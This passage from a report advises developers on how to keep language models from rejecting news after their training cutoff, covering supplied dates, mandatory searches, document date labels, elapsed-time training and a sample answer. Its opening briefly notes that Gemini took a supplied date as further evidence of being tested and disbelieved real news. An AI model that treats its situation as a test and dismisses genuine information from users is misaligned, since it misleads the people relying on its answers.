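A model needs to be given the date, but that may not be enough to stop it from rejecting real news. The results on the Vietnamese map don't show that a date prevents this, and in one case Gemini took the date in its prompt as further evidence of a test. Anthropic's comparison with an informed person from June could help because it gives the model an ordinary reason for not recognising the news.

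Stating a date does little harm to a model's performance. In tests by Zahran and colleagues, switching between ordinary dates typically moved benchmark scores by about 2 points. They cite earlier work in which changing only a prompt's formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 points, though that figure is an extreme case.

Before adding a date, a developer should check whether the prompt already contains one. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes calling Alibaba's Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The model gave the correct date even though the system prompt was empty and it had no tools or internet access, so the provider must have added the date. If the developer then adds a local date, the two can disagree, as they did in Bogotá. Labelling the time zone didn't help in that case, so the best solution is to remove one of the dates.

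A stated cutoff lets the model calculate how much news it has missed, but a wrong one can be worse than none. In the GPT-5.4 case that dmarkin reported, the wrong cutoff was in a prompt that OpenAI adds to every request, so developers couldn't delete it. They could have added the official date to their own instructions, but the model might still have followed OpenAI's prompt. Developers can find such errors quickly by asking the model for its cutoff and comparing the answer with the official date.

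### Making the model search

A model that decides whether to search may not do so when its information is outdated, because it doesn't realize that anything has changed. For questions about current office-holders, prices, laws and recent events, it is safer for the software to require a search. The model should also open at least one relevant page, since Walters and colleagues found fewer outdated answers when models did. Requiring searches will waste some of them on facts that haven't changed.

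Google also suggests having the model check what it can do before it answers. In its example, the model must first check that it can reach the New York Times home page. If it can't, it must reply "No Info" and stop. This might have shortened Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3, because he had forgotten to switch search on. But a model can be wrong about its own tools, so having the software detect that search is off and tell the model is more reliable.

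A search tool may also let the model choose the dates it covers. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested how these dates affect agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. They hid half or three-quarters of the words in summaries of scientific breakthroughs and had agents fill them in using Google searches. In one experiment, the search covered only pages from before a set date, which was either the publication date of the paper on the breakthrough, three years earlier, or three years later. The set date affected how well the agents did, though less so with stronger models.

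In a second experiment, the agents had to choose from a set of search tools that each covered a single year. They chose the latest year by default, but tried others when instructed to reason step by step. This instruction had opposite effects on the two models tested. The researchers scored how close each completed summary was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. For summaries of 2015 papers with half the words hidden, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.78 to 0.86, while GPT-3.5's fell from 0.79 to 0.61.

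These models are old, and they may have seen some of the papers in training. The default would also have been right for a question about today's minister, but not for the importer who needs the customs duty from July 2021. A model should therefore work out which period the question concerns before it limits a search. Date filters let newer material through, so the model still has to read the dates on the pages.

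A tool that returns the current date is worth adding for long jobs, because a date given at the top of a conversation becomes wrong if the user returns a week later or an agent works past midnight. But models seldom call such a tool unprompted, so software should insert the new date with each question and leave the tool for checks during a job.

### Showing the model a document's dates

A developer who passes documents to a model should label the publication and revision dates separately and usually leave out the collection date, which misled the five open models that Oh and colleagues tested. If the source is an official register that records when a rule stopped applying, the developer should include that date too.

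Labels should also include the source of a date. "The page gives its date as 20 November 2026" is more accurate than "Published 20 November 2026" if nobody has checked it. No one has tested whether models would use that distinction, and sorting pages by date would still benefit people who forge dates.

### Training a model to expect that time has passed

Most research on time in language models has aims other than helping them reason about their own training cutoff. The earlier studies described in *TIME* (2026) cover dated facts, the order of events and changing knowledge, and treat time mainly as part of the world the model describes. A model that knows when everything happened may still not allow for the months since its own training. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) examined whether models know that time passes, but left open which stage of training gives them that ability.

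On models' doubt about the date, later experiments point to supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind probably came closest to testing a direct remedy when it replaced Gemini's answers. Filtering out the date prompts had almost no effect, so a developer needs to add good examples as well as remove bad ones.

The work on OLMo 2 by van Adrichem and colleagues suggests a simple addition to the SFT examples, a line in the system prompt with the current year. The model learned to read this line even though every example in their data had the same year, 2023. But its choice of tense mostly didn't follow the stated year.

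*TiMoE* (2025) builds time into pretraining by dividing the training text into periods and training a separate model, called an expert, on each. When a question carries a date, the system uses only the experts whose data comes from that date or earlier, which helps keep later knowledge out of answers about the past. It showed better awareness of time than other models of similar size, and developers can add an expert for a new period without retraining the old ones. But for any date after the newest expert's data, the system uses every expert, so it treats a question from one month later the same as one from two years later.

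Developers could train models directly on elapsed time, using examples with stated dates from a month to two or three years after the cutoff. For the shorter gaps, they could use real articles published between pretraining and SFT. For the longer ones, they could move the dates in older articles forward, but this would put some events in impossible years, such as a Summer Olympics in 2027. The examples should include forged, stale and misdated documents alongside genuine ones, with answers that judge each by its source and by other reports. If every recent document were genuine, the model would learn to trust recent dates. If a model prone to date disbelief wrote the answers, the model trained on them could pick up the same habit.

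### A worked response

Suppose that the user asks on 6 December 2026 who the minister is. Software adds "As of 6 December 2026" to the question and requires a search. The model finds the November article, opens it, and then looks for an independent report and the government's own list of ministers. All three agree. With invented names, its answer could be:

> As of 6 December 2026, the minister is Jonas Weber. He replaced Marta Lind, who resigned on 20 November. Two newspapers reported her resignation separately, and the government's list of ministers now names Weber.

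The current minister's name comes first because some users and software will read no further. The date shows anyone who finds the answer later how old it is. The answer doesn't mention the training cutoff, which no longer matters once the model has checked newer sources.

If search is off and the user has pasted in only the November article, the model has less to go on:

> The article you pasted, dated 20 November 2026, reports that Marta Lind has resigned as minister. My training data ends in June 2026, when she was still in office, so I wouldn't know about a resignation in November. I can't search the web here to confirm it, but the government's website should list the current minister.
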